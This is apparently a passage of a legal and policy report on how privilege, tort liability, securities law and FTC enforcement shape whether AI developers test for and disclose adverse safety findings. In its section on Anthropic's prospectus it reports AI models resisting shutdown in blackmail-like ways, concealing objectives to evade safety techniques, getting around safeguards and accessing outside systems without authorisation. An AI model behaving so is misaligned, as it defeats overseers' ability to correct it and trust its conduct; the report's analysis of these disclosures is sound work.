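Attorney-client privilege lets a client refuse to disclose in court confidential communications with a lawyer about legal advice. The privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so the developer could not hide the 82% result by emailing it to its legal department, though it could usually withhold the lawyer's reply.

The privilege has a *crime-fraud exception*, which applies when a client uses a lawyer's advice to further a crime or fraud. Plaintiffs suing tobacco companies invoked it to seek documents about research that the industry's lawyers had overseen. In *Haines v. Liggett Group* (1992), the Third Circuit threw out a ruling for the plaintiffs because the companies had not been given a proper chance to argue against applying the exception. In 1998 a Minnesota judge applied it and ordered the industry to release about 39,000 documents.

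In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court applied the crime-fraud exception to attorney-client privilege in a case against Meta. Her *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* concerned four documents from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta was already facing federal litigation over teenagers' mental health. In two of them, researchers relayed lawyers' advice to remove parts of research showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use those findings. A third described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on mental health. The fourth was about a presentation on harmful content that researchers planned to give to executives.

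D.C. also argued that Meta had given up its privilege by publicly denying that it buried unwelcome research. Williams rejected that argument because Meta had not revealed any specific legal advice. But she ordered Meta to hand over the documents because she found probable cause to believe it had used its lawyers' advice to obscure its liability. She did not decide whether it had. Meta disagreed and said it had not deleted or destroyed any findings, according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

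Two California courts examined the same documents in January 2026 and refused to apply the exception. *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supported Meta, summarises their reasons. The federal court had sworn statements from employees, which Williams had declined to consider, and noted that the research still existed in versions from before and after the lawyers' advice. The Los Angeles court held that lawyers may advise a company confidentially on what to research, how to describe the results and whether to publish them, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation.

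The D.C. Court of Appeals let Williams's orders stand in July, but it did not endorse her reasoning. It could intervene only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" her conclusion, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026). D.C. settled its lawsuit the next month.

In May 2026 a federal magistrate judge took a more practical approach to another disputed document. He ordered Meta to produce the original version of a slide deck that its lawyers had wanted to change, but let the company withhold the lawyers' messages, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026). The states could then compare the versions themselves. This seems fairer than Williams's approach, because lawyers have legitimate reasons to edit research reports, for example when an employee has presented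 a guess as the company's conclusion.

But a court can order a company to produce an original only if one exists. If the chatbot developer's lawyer persuades the company not to run the longer test, there will be no 82% result to hand over, and the lawyer's advice will probably stay secret.

### Does liability reward companies that don't test?

Olson (2026), in *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI*, predicts that records of warnings and testing will shape court rulings against AI companies too. The $42 billion combines the $17 billion settlement with a $25 billion penalty Meta received in October 2026 for misleading Facebook users about privacy. Meta expects to win its appeal, and legal experts expect a court to reduce the penalty.

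With so much money involved, companies have a reason to worry about what they write down. The argument that liability discourages testing goes as follows:

1. A company that tests its product creates records of what is wrong with it.
2. Plaintiffs and regulators can obtain those records.
3. The records help them prove that the company knew about a danger, which can increase what it has to pay.
4. A company that never tested has no such records, so it pays less for the same harm.
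5. Companies know this, so they test less.

The Meta cases amply show how valuable internal records are to plaintiffs. It is less certain that a company saves money by not testing, because a company that finds a fault can also fix it. Suppose a chatbot has a fault that could lead to a lawsuit and a $40 million judgment. With invented probabilities, the expected judgments are:

| What the company does | Chance of a lawsuit | Chance of losing it | Expected judgment |
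| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never tests | 20% | 25% | $2 million |
| Tests, finds the fault and ignores it | 20% | 75% | $6 million |
| Tests, finds the fault and fixes it | 4% | 50% | $0.8 million |

Testing and ignoring the result is the most expensive choice. Testing and fixing the fault saves $1.2 million compared with never testing, so it is worthwhile if the test and fix together cost less than that. If the fix would cost $5 million, a company that cares only about money does better by not testing. The argument that liability discourages testing is strongest for serious faults that nobody knows how to fix cheaply, which may include some of the most important ones in AI.

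Existing law reduces the advantage of not testing. Under the FTC's substantiation rule, a company must test before it advertises a safety rate, but the rule does not affect a company that makes no safety claims.

A company can also be liable for what it should have found out. In the asbestos case *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held that manufacturers must test their products and know the dangers as well as an expert would. If most AI developers test their models in long conversations, one that doesn't will struggle to argue that its decision was reasonable. But the plaintiff has to show what a proper test would have found, possibly years after the developer withdrew the model.

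Mandatory testing would remove a company's choice about whether to test, but the company could formally comply and still reveal little. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess the risks they create. KGI compared Meta's and TikTok's public reports under that law with internal documents from American lawsuits and found a consistent gap between the companies' safety claims and their data. A testing law would need to specify what companies must measure and let a regulator see the raw results.

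### Evidence that companies have restricted research

Facebook tightened access to some internal discussion groups after Haugen's disclosures, according to Fox Business' *Facebook restricts employee access to some internal discussion groups*. Sattizahn, who worked at Meta from 2018 to 2024, alleged that lawyers had to approve research at every stage, and that Meta halted studies, softened reports and had recordings and notes destroyed.

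In one of his studies of virtual reality, 44% of users reported harm in the previous three weeks, ranging from rudeness to sexual advances. He said Meta then removed questions about psychological harm because it considered the answers too "risky" to know. Cayce Savage, who led research on young people's safety in virtual reality, testified that Meta had told her not to investigate what kinds of harm children were experiencing, according to WCPO's *Whistleblowers say Meta hid harms to children on its virtual reality platforms*.

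Meta rejected these accusations and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022. In August 2026, one of its senior data analysts told a Tennessee jury that the company should not publish its user research because people would misinterpret it, as they had after a famous leak (Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*). This concern gives a company a reason to keep its research private but not to stop doing it.

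Most of this evidence comes from one company, and much of it from former employees who are highly critical of it. The restrictions after Haugen's disclosures may have been a response to bad publicity rather than the risk of being sued. The documents in the D.C. case are better evidence that liability affects research, because in them researchers wrote that lawyers were citing lawsuits and investigations. Nobody has measured how many studies companies never start because they fear liability. Some developers do publish bad results voluntarily, as Anthropic did with its long-conversation tests.

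### Ways to protect testing

A *self-evaluation privilege* would keep a company's internal safety reviews out of court. Some American courts have recognised a version of it, particularly for hospitals reviewing their own mistakes. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit refused to apply it to a shipping company's routine safety reviews, on the grounds that companies have other good reasons to conduct them. For AI, a broad privilege would do more harm than good, because the chatbot's developer could advertise its 99% result while preventing a court from seeing the 82% result.

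A *safe harbour* would reduce the penalty for companies that report a problem and fix it. For decades, the US Environmental Protection Agency has been able to waive the punitive part of a fine if a company finds its own violation, reports it within 21 days and promptly corrects it. The agency can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the law. Under a similar rule, the chatbot's developer might avoid civil penalties by reporting the 82% result, withdrawing the slogan and adding a safeguard. Injured users could still sue. The rule would preserve the evidence and give companies a reason to look for faults, although it would help less if a fault had no known fix.

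Requiring AI developers to register their tests would make it harder to hide bad results. GlaxoSmithKline had to publish summaries of its drug trials after the Paxil case, but an AI register would work best if developers entered each test before running it. A regulator could then see whether a clean result came from the first attempt or the tenth. Developers test models constantly, so the rule would have to be limited to something like the tests they use to approve a release or support a public claim. It would also have to require testing, or a company could avoid registering bad results by running fewer tests.

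Outside evaluators could run the tests that a company would rather avoid. Under Meta's settlement, the public will see summaries of the auditor's findings, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). But the auditor has no access to privileged material, so Meta can still withhold its lawyers' advice about research. An AI developer's contract with an evaluator should require the evaluator to send adverse findings to a named executive and a regulator. Otherwise the developer could use the evaluator to keep bad news out of its own files, as Sattizahn says Meta did with its contractors.

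## What investors must be told

A parent wants to know whether a chatbot is dangerous. A shareholder also wants to know whether the danger will cost the company money. If a company misleads investors about that and its share price falls when the truth comes out, they usually sue under Rule 10b-5, the fraud rule at issue in *Macquarie*. They have to prove six things:

1. The company told them something false, or a half-truth, about a material fact.
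2. It acted with scienter, meaning intent to deceive or extreme recklessness.
3. The statement had a connection with the purchase or sale of a security.
4. They relied on the statement.
5. They lost money.
6. The deception caused the loss.

The SEC can enforce the rule without proving that anyone relied on the statement or lost money.

An advertisement meant for customers can be connected closely enough with share sales for investors to sue over it. Carter-Wallace advertised its epilepsy drug Felbatol in medical journals. In 1998 the Second Circuit refused to rule out an investor suit over those advertisements, because financial analysts might use them to judge the company's prospects. Investors could make the same argument about the chatbot slogan "safe 99% of the time".

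### When a test result matters to investors

In 1977 and 1978, Basic Inc. publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger, while it was talking to Combustion Engineering, which later agreed to buy it. Investors who had sold their shares before the deal sued. In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly changed the "total mix" of available information. For an event that may never happen, a court weighs how likely it is and how much it would matter to the company.

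Suppose the developer in the chatbot example is worth $10 billion and has just learned that 18% of long conversations about self-harm contain an unsafe reply. With invented numbers, the balance might look like this:

| Possible consequence | Probability | Cost | Probability × cost | Share of company's value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineers add a safeguard | 90% | $10 million | $9 million | 0.09% |
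| Schools cancel their contracts | 20% | $500 million | $100 million | 1% |
| A regulator forces the chatbot off the market | 5% | $6 billion | $300 million | 3% |

The least likely outcome matters most, but the multiplication is only a guide because the court spoke of balancing the two factors and set no threshold. SEC staff have warned since 1999 against assuming that an error in a company's accounts is immaterial if it is below 5%.

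Securities law can require a company to discuss a danger to the public, but it measures that danger by the damage to investors. Shareholders cannot lose more than they invested, so a 1% chance that an AI system kills everyone counts for no more than a 1% chance that the company goes bankrupt.

Matrixx, which made the cold remedy Zicam, had to defend its silence about evidence much weaker than the chatbot's 82% result. Zicam accounted for about 70% of the company's sales. Doctors had told Matrixx about patients who lost their sense of smell after using Zicam, but the company forecast strong growth and called claims of a link "completely unfounded and misleading". In February 2004 a television program covered the reports, and Matrixx's shares fell from $13.05 to $9.94 in a day.

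In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), Matrixx argued that it had received too few adverse reports to be statistically significant. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that cut-off because doctors and regulators often act on weaker evidence, and investors know it. The justices added that the mere existence of adverse reports does not make them material, and that courts should consider their source, content and context. Two failures in a company's main product, reported by several teams, might be material, while the same failures in a rushed pilot of a minor feature probably would not be.

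### Half-truths and opinions

Under *Macquarie*, a company may stay silent on a subject it has never raised. The justices compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert.

If the developer tells investors that its chatbot passed 99% of its self-harm tests but omits the 82% result, it has told a half-truth. If it tells them only that the chatbot handles 10 million conversations a month, the 82% result does not change the meaning of that number, and Rule 10b-5 does not require the developer to disclose it. Many statements between these two are open to argument. A developer that says it "tests for self-harm risks" has raised the subject of testing, but a court might not think it has implied anything about the results.

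Companies often state safety claims as opinions. Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, told investors that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued it over alleged kickbacks. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), Justice Kagan wrote that a sincere opinion is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can still mislead investors if the company omits facts about its basis that they would expect to know. Her example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

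In *Omnicare*, the Supreme Court also said that companies need not disclose every internal disagreement. If one junior lawyer had doubts and six senior colleagues did not, the company could leave the doubts out. So a developer that writes "we believe our chatbot is safe for teenagers" does not have to mention one researcher's objection. It would risk liability if it had never tested the chatbot with teenagers, or if its safety team had advised against the launch. *Omnicare* concerned a public offering, but in 2017 the Ninth Circuit applied the same approach to Rule 10b-5.

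### Proving intent without the files

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 made securities fraud harder to plead. To survive a motion to dismiss, investors must allege facts that create a "strong inference" of scienter. In *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), the Supreme Court held that this inference must be at least as convincing as any innocent explanation.

For example, a finance director might quote the 99% figure on an earnings call because the safety team's monthly report covered only single-message tests. That is careless, but not obviously fraud. If someone had emailed the director the 82% result a week earlier, the innocent explanation would be much less convincing.

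The same Act generally stops discovery while a court considers a motion to dismiss. Investors therefore can't demand the internal evaluations that would show what the company knew until they have other evidence of it. They depend on whistleblowers, journalists and documents unsealed in other cases for that evidence. A state attorney general can demand files before suing, which makes it much easier to start a case.

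### Tracing the loss to the lie

Investors who sue a listed company over a misleading statement rarely have to prove that they read it. In *Basic*, the Supreme Court allowed courts to presume that the market price reflects public information, so anyone who buys at that price relies on the information indirectly. The company can rebut the presumption by showing that the statement did not affect the price. In a 2021 case against Goldman Sachs, the court held that a statement's vagueness can help show that it had no effect. A developer could make that argument more easily about "safety is at the heart of our work" than about a specific failure rate.

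Investors also have to prove *loss causation*. In *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005), the Supreme Court held that paying an inflated price is not enough, because a buyer who resells before the truth comes out may get the inflated price back. Suppose the chatbot developer's shares fall from $50 to $42 on the day a newspaper publishes the 82% result, while other AI companies' shares fall by 6%. The general decline accounts for about $3 of the $8 drop, so investors can attribute at most $5 to the news about the chatbot.

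In November 2021, Ohio's attorney general sued Meta on behalf of a public pension fund, alleging that the company had misled investors about its products' effects on children. He said shareholders lost more than $100 billion as Frances Haugen's disclosures came out. But on October 4, the day after Haugen's television interview, Facebook's services went down worldwide for about six hours. An expert would have to separate the two events' effects on that day's share price.

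Another shareholder, Matt Eisner, sued over what Meta had told investors about child safety in its proxy statements, the documents a company sends shareholders before they vote. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the suit in 2024, partly because Eisner had not shown that the alleged omissions caused shareholders an economic loss. The states that sued Meta under consumer law did not need to prove that kind of loss.

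### Correcting and updating old statements

In *Stransky v. Cummins Engine* (1995), the Seventh Circuit distinguished a duty to correct from a duty to update. A company that learns its statement of fact was wrong when made has a duty to correct it, even if it believed the statement at the time. A duty to update would apply to statements that were accurate when made but became outdated because of later events. The Seventh Circuit rejected that duty, while the Third Circuit has recognised a narrow version of it.

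Suppose the chatbot's developer, which got its 82% result in April, had told analysts in February that 99% of *conversations* were safe. If the model has not changed, the April test shows the February statement was wrong from the start, and the company should correct it. If an update in March made the model worse, the February statement may have been accurate, and whether the developer has a duty to update it could depend on which court hears the case.

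The distinction often matters less in practice than it seems, because listed companies speak to investors every quarter, and repeating an old figure counts as a new statement.

### Warning about something that has already happened

Company filings include a section called *risk factors*, which lists what could go wrong. Lawyers usually write about what "may" or "could" happen, which can mislead investors if the problem has already occurred.

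In spring 2018, Google found that a bug in its social network, Google+, had let outside developers see private profile data for about three years. Its legal and policy staff warned senior executives in a memo that disclosing the bug would immediately attract regulators' interest. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. Those risk factors described security failures as something that could happen. The Wall Street Journal revealed the bug in October.

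In *In re Alphabet* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let investors sue over the quarterly reports. Alphabet pointed out that it had fixed the bug before filing them, but the court said the fix did not remove the effect on a business that depends on users' trust. Alphabet later agreed to settle for $350 million.

The Ninth Circuit went further in *In re Facebook* (2023). Facebook had warned investors that improper access to user data could harm its reputation. By then it knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained user data, but the scandal had not yet caused that harm. The majority held that the warning could still mislead investors because the improper access had already happened. A dissenting judge thought Facebook had warned only about harm to its business, which had not yet happened.

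Facebook had already agreed in 2019 to pay the SEC a $100 million penalty over the same events. The SEC alleged that for more than two years the company had presented misuse of data as hypothetical when it knew of a real case, and that it had told reporters it had found no evidence of wrongdoing. Facebook neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The SEC relied on provisions that require only negligence, so it did not have to prove scienter.

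Other courts have been more sympathetic to companies. In a 2015 case about the restaurant group Yum! Brands, the Sixth Circuit reasoned that risk factors describe possible future events, not past ones. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024, after oral argument, without deciding the question.

Whether a warning that something could happen implies that it hasn't happened yet probably depends on how ordinary the event is. Readers will assume from "a fire could destroy our factory" that the factory is still standing, but they won't assume from "employees may resign" that nobody ever has. Investors know that chatbots make mistakes, so a general warning about errors does not imply a perfect record. They are much less likely to know that a chatbot fails in nearly a fifth of long conversations about self-harm.

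### What changes when a company goes public

Section 11 of the Securities Act, which covers registration statements, gives investors a much easier case than Rule 10b-5 does:

| | Rule 10b-5 | Section 11 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statements covered | Any statement connected with buying or selling securities | The registration statement as it stood when it took effect |
| The company's state of mind | Investors must prove scienter | An innocent mistake is enough |
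| Reliance | Investors must prove it, often with the help of a presumption | Investors usually don't have to prove it |
| Cause of the loss | Investors must show that the deception caused it | The company must show that something else did |
| Missing information | Half-truths | Half-truths, and material facts that SEC rules required |

The company's directors, the executives who signed the filing and the banks that sold the shares can also be liable. Unlike the company, they can defend themselves by showing that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the filing. A bank that sells shares in an AI developer therefore has reason to ask for the developer's internal evaluations and read more than the summary.

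The damages are limited. Suppose the chatbot's developer sells 100 million shares at $50 each, and the price rises to $60 and then falls to $35 by the time investors sue. An investor who bought at $50 can claim up to $15 a share. So can one who bought at $60 and lost $25, because anything paid above the offering price doesn't count. If the developer proves that a general market decline caused $9 of the drop, it owes $6 a share, or $600 million if every share qualifies.

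In *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court held that investors who challenge a registration statement must show that their own shares were registered under it. That becomes difficult once employees and early backers start selling other shares on the same exchange.

SEC rules require a prospectus to describe the material factors that make the investment risky, and they discourage generic warnings that could apply to any company. A listed company can rely on *Macquarie* to leave an adverse finding out of an earnings call, but it must disclose it in a prospectus if the finding is one of the main reasons its shares are risky.

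The 1995 Act's safe harbour protects many predictions by listed companies from private lawsuits if the company identifies them as predictions and adds meaningful warnings. Congress excluded initial public offerings from this protection. A company going public can still argue under older case law that its specific warnings kept a prediction from misleading anyone, but that argument does not apply to a false account of what its tests have already found.

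### Selling shares privately

AI developers raised large sums from private investors before any of them went public. Private sales of securities can be exempt from registration, in which case Section 11 does not apply, but Rule 10b-5 still does. The SEC has used the antifraud rules against private companies that exaggerated what their AI could do.

Theranos, the best-known case involving a private company, raised more than $700 million from investors after telling them that its small analyser could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood. The SEC alleged in 2018 that the device could perform only a few of these tests and that Theranos ran most of them on other companies' machines. Theranos and its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the allegations. A jury later convicted Holmes of federal wire fraud for deceiving investors.

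Investors in a private company usually cannot use the presumption from *Basic*, because private shares have no efficient market price. They have to show that they personally relied on what the company told them. But a large investor can ask for test results before investing and insist on written promises about them. If the chatbot's developer gave such an investor a slide with the 99% result and left out the 82% result, the slide would be good evidence of a half-truth.

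### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's public offering is the first large test of how a company that specialises in AI models describes its adverse findings under these rules. The registration statement it filed on October 26, 2026 was a draft. It filed a second amendment on November 10, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026). In a notice that day, Anthropic (2026) said the registration statement had not yet taken effect.

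The offering went ahead later that month and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares closed their first day at just over $97, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026), which implies an offering price of about $83. A Section 11 claim would have to challenge the final text, which may differ from the October draft.

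In that draft, Anthropic mixed accounts of past events with warnings about possible future ones. The table draws on Mills, ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) and Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

| Subject | What Anthropic stated as fact | What it stated as a possibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons | Its most capable models have shown abilities that could give meaningful help to people developing chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons | Misuse in biology could do even more harm than AI-assisted cyberattacks have done |
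| Safeguards | People have got around them | People may do so again, or the safeguards may not work as intended |
| Resisting control | AI models, including its own, have behaved in ways resembling blackmail, including attempts to resist being shut down | AI systems could take harmful actions independently and at scale |
| Measuring alignment | Its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives | Its ability to measure how well they are aligned with its intentions may decline |
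| Use inside Anthropic | Its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including on safety | Misaligned behaviour could undermine that work or affect the training of future models |

*Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that Anthropic also stated as fact that its models had accessed outside systems without authorisation, and that it disclosed the open FTC inquiry.

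Anthropic wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". By disclosing that this has already happened, the company avoids the mistake that Alphabet and Facebook allegedly made. The statement omits how often it happens, so it would fit a safeguard that fails once in a million attempts as well as one that fails once in six. Whether investors need the rate depends on how much it would matter to the business.

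Anthropic's statement that it found no evidence of its models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks is only as reliable as the investigation behind it. Under *Omnicare*, investors can expect a company that reports such a conclusion to have investigated properly and disclosed any serious evidence against it.

### What the critics say

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the company plays down the danger. He complains that it mentions existential risk briefly and only in the passive voice, and treats most alignment problems as prosaic. The passage ABC News quoted does use the passive voice. Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised" inside and outside the company about catastrophic or existential risks, which leaves open what the company itself thinks.

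That is a fair criticism of the writing, but it would be hard to turn into a lawsuit. Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly estimated a 10% to 25% chance that AI will destroy humanity. Investors could easily find that estimate, so leaving it out may not have changed the total mix of information. The case would be different if executives had privately settled on a much higher number.

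Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. This would matter to investors for the opposite reason, since money spent on safety may reduce profits. Anthropic told them on the cover of its prospectus that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects. A developer could therefore mislead customers by exaggerating its commitment to safety, and investors by understating what that commitment will cost.

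Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic described AI's risks to shareholders but not to everyone else. The company mentioned people's overreliance on AI only once, in passing, and did not mention the loss of professional skills. He proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" that would cover such harms. His complaint is about securities law, which requires companies to describe risks to the investment. An AI developer could comply fully and still tell the public little about dangers to people other than its investors.

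Chakravorti also noticed Anthropic's warning to investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". The concern is reasonable, because disclosing a danger may make it harder for investors to sue, but consumers can use the disclosure as evidence that the company knew. If a developer admits in its prospectus that its safeguards are incomplete but promises on its website that they keep children safe, a state attorney general can cite the two documents as evidence that the company misled consumers.

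### Other developers' filings

Before Anthropic published its prospectus, it was unclear how a developer would describe such risks. In September 2026, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* included mock risk factors, one of which warned that the company's products might cause civilisation to collapse. Semafor also wondered how OpenAI's lawyers would handle the subject in its offering documents.

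SpaceX, which develops AI models, raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, CBS News reported. Section 11 applies to its registration statement, so buyers could sue over even an innocent mistake in its account of AI risks.

Older technology companies have tended to write in more general terms. Microsoft has warned investors since 2018 that "AI algorithms may be flawed", which is true of every AI system. The warning is unlikely to mislead investors, because few would conclude from it that Microsoft's algorithms had no flaws, but it does little to help them compare one developer with another.

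### If the chatbot's prospectus says failures "could" occur

Suppose the chatbot's developer goes public after its longer test. Its lawyers can describe the problem in several ways:

| Wording in the prospectus | What remains wrong with it |
| --- | --- |
| "Our chatbot could give unsafe replies" | It presents as a possibility something the company has already observed |
| "Our chatbot has given unsafe replies and may do so again" | It gives no idea how common the problem is |
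| "In our tests, 18% of twenty-exchange conversations about self-harm contained an unsafe reply" | Investors may still need to know what it could cost the company |

The developer could defend the first version by arguing that nothing has happened yet. Alphabet's bug exposed real people's data, and Cambridge Analytica obtained real Facebook users' data, whereas the developer has seen its chatbot fail only with simulated users. This defence is stronger if the prospectus warned that a user could be hurt than if it warned that the chatbot could give unsafe replies, because the test produced unsafe replies but hurt no one.

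Even then, the result may be a material fact that investors needed to understand the warning. An investor who knows about the 18% would read "A user could be hurt" differently from one who assumes it is a routine legal precaution, particularly if the company depends on contracts with schools.

The developer would have a stronger defence if the chatbot were a minor product. If it brought in 0.1% of revenue and the company could withdraw it without much damage to the rest of the business, the finding might not matter to investors. The finding would still matter to parents, and the FTC could still challenge the slogan.

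Suppose the developer goes public in March and does not run the longer test until April. If its prospectus said that 99% of conversations about self-harm were safe, and the model has not changed since, the April result would help show that the statement was false in March. Investors could not prove scienter, because nobody at the company had the result yet. But Section 11 does not require scienter, so the company could still owe them damages.

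## How regulators police claims about AI products

The FTC has brought cases against AI companies whose advertising did not match their products' test results. In three cases settled between late 2024 and August 2025, it compared specific claims with specific evidence.

| Product | What the company advertised | Evidence the FTC cited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evolv Express, a weapons scanner | It detects all weapons, ignores harmless items and cuts labour costs by 70% | It missed a seven-inch knife at a school, and at higher sensitivity its false alarm rate rose as high as 50% |
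| IntelliVision's facial recognition software | It has one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and "zero gender or racial bias" | It ranked outside the top 100 in federal tests, and its error rates differed by sex and race |
| Workado's AI Content Detector | It tells human writing from AI writing with 98.3% accuracy | On non-academic text, its accuracy was 74.5% at best |

Because all three companies settled, no court tested the FTC's allegations.

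### Evolv's two test reports

Evolv's scanners stand at the entrances of schools, stadiums and hospitals. In October 2022, a student was stabbed with a knife that a school's scanner had missed. The school then raised the scanner's sensitivity, which led to false alarms.

Evolv had better evidence than this about what its scanners could miss. NCS4, a university research centre, had tested them at an Ohio stadium in 2021. According to NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities*, Evolv withheld a 52-page report showing that the scanner had detected most guns but only 58% of knives, and released a 25-page report in which it did relatively well. The longer report became public because someone released it by mistake in response to a records request.

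According to *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024), Evolv advertised these tests as validation by a "fully independent third party", but the FTC alleged that the company had helped design the experiment and had worked with NCS4 to remove negative information from the report. Of the three cases, this one is most like a developer hiding an adverse finding, because Evolv allegedly knew about the bad results and edited them out.

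The court order attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bars Evolv from making claims about detection, false alarms or test results without adequate evidence. Evolv must judge that evidence "in light of the entire body of relevant and reliable evidence", so it cannot rely only on favorable reports. Under the same wording, the developer in the chatbot example would have to consider its 82% result before advertising 99%.

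Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Evolv (2024) said that the inquiry was about "past marketing language" and that the FTC had not challenged the fundamental effectiveness of its technology. The scanners stayed on sale, but the marketing could also affect safety, because a school decides how many guards it needs partly from what it believes the scanner will catch.

### What "zero bias" means

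IntelliVision had submitted its algorithm to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that runs the tests, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* (2025). The company also claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces, but the FTC alleged that it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of those images.

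The claim about bias was harder to judge, because people disagree about what bias is. In a second *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), Ferguson wrote that unequal error rates are not necessarily the best definition. A developer might mean that it had no discriminatory intent, or that it had tried hard to avoid artificial disparities. But IntelliVision had not told customers which meaning it intended, so Ferguson thought it needed evidence for every reasonable one. These included equal error rates, which the software did not have.

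The same reasoning would apply to an AI developer that calls its product "safe 99% of the time". If reasonable parents could take that to refer to either single replies or whole conversations, the developer needs evidence for both, and it has evidence only for single replies. It could avoid the problem by writing "99% of single replies", though that might reassure fewer parents.

IntelliVision's order lasts 20 years. The company may not make claims about accuracy or bias without competent testing, and it must keep records of each test's date, method and results, including how many people's faces the test used.

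### Workado's 98.3%

Workado's detector ran on a model that students in Norway had made for an undergraduate thesis and put online for anyone to use. They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado told customers that its detector was trained on blog posts and Wikipedia and could also recognise text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4. At one point the company charged $49 a month for unlimited use.

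The FTC alleged in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* that Workado had taken the 98.3% figure from the students' results on academic writing. Workado never ran its own test, and its customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other plain prose. The students had also tested that kind of text, and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written samples.

The FTC's consumer protection director, Chris Mufarrige, said the product "did no better than a coin toss". That is fair if the question is how often it caught AI writing, but not if the question is how often it accused a human. Suppose the 74.5% and 53.2% figures come from the same test, and half of the texts in it were AI-written. The detector must then have classified about 96% of the human texts correctly, since

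(53.2% + 95.8%) ÷ 2 = 74.5%.

Flipping a coin would have led to false accusations against half of the human writers. Workado's advertised accuracy was still badly wrong for its customers. An accuracy of 98.3% means 17 mistakes in every 1,000 texts, while 74.5% means 255.

The students had posted all their results online, good and bad, but this did not protect Workado. A developer may therefore be unable to rely on having published its bad result in a system card.

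Workado must now have evidence before it makes a claim, keep that evidence, and email customers about the settlement. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) adds that the company must describe its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. A customer could then check what kind of text the percentage refers to.

### Texas and the one-in-100,000 error rate

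State attorneys general have applied similar rules to AI companies. Pieces Technologies sells software that summarises hospital patients' conditions. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. A hallucination is a false or misleading statement that the AI produces. The Texas Attorney General said the company's metrics were likely inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals, at least four of which were supplying it with patient data.

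Pieces settled in September 2024 without paying a penalty. It told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and stood by its stated rate of severe hallucinations. The company told Healthcare Dive that it selects summaries at random, a second AI flags any that may contain a severe hallucination, and a doctor reviews the flagged ones. Pieces pointed out that the industry has no standard way to classify such errors.

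A rate that low is hard to prove. Even if Pieces checked perfectly and found no severe hallucinations, it would need to check about 300,000 summaries to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000. The method also depends on the second AI, because a doctor won't see an error that the AI fails to flag. None of this shows that the rate was wrong. Texas did not answer Healthcare Dive's question about how it had investigated, so outsiders cannot tell which side had the better evidence.

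According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), the settlement requires Pieces to explain what any advertised metric means and how the company calculated it, or to hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. Pieces must also disclose product limitations that it knows or could reasonably know about, including risks to patients, so it cannot avoid this duty by declining to test. The FTC's ordinary rule against deception would not require these disclosures from a company that made no claims.

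### What money the FTC can obtain

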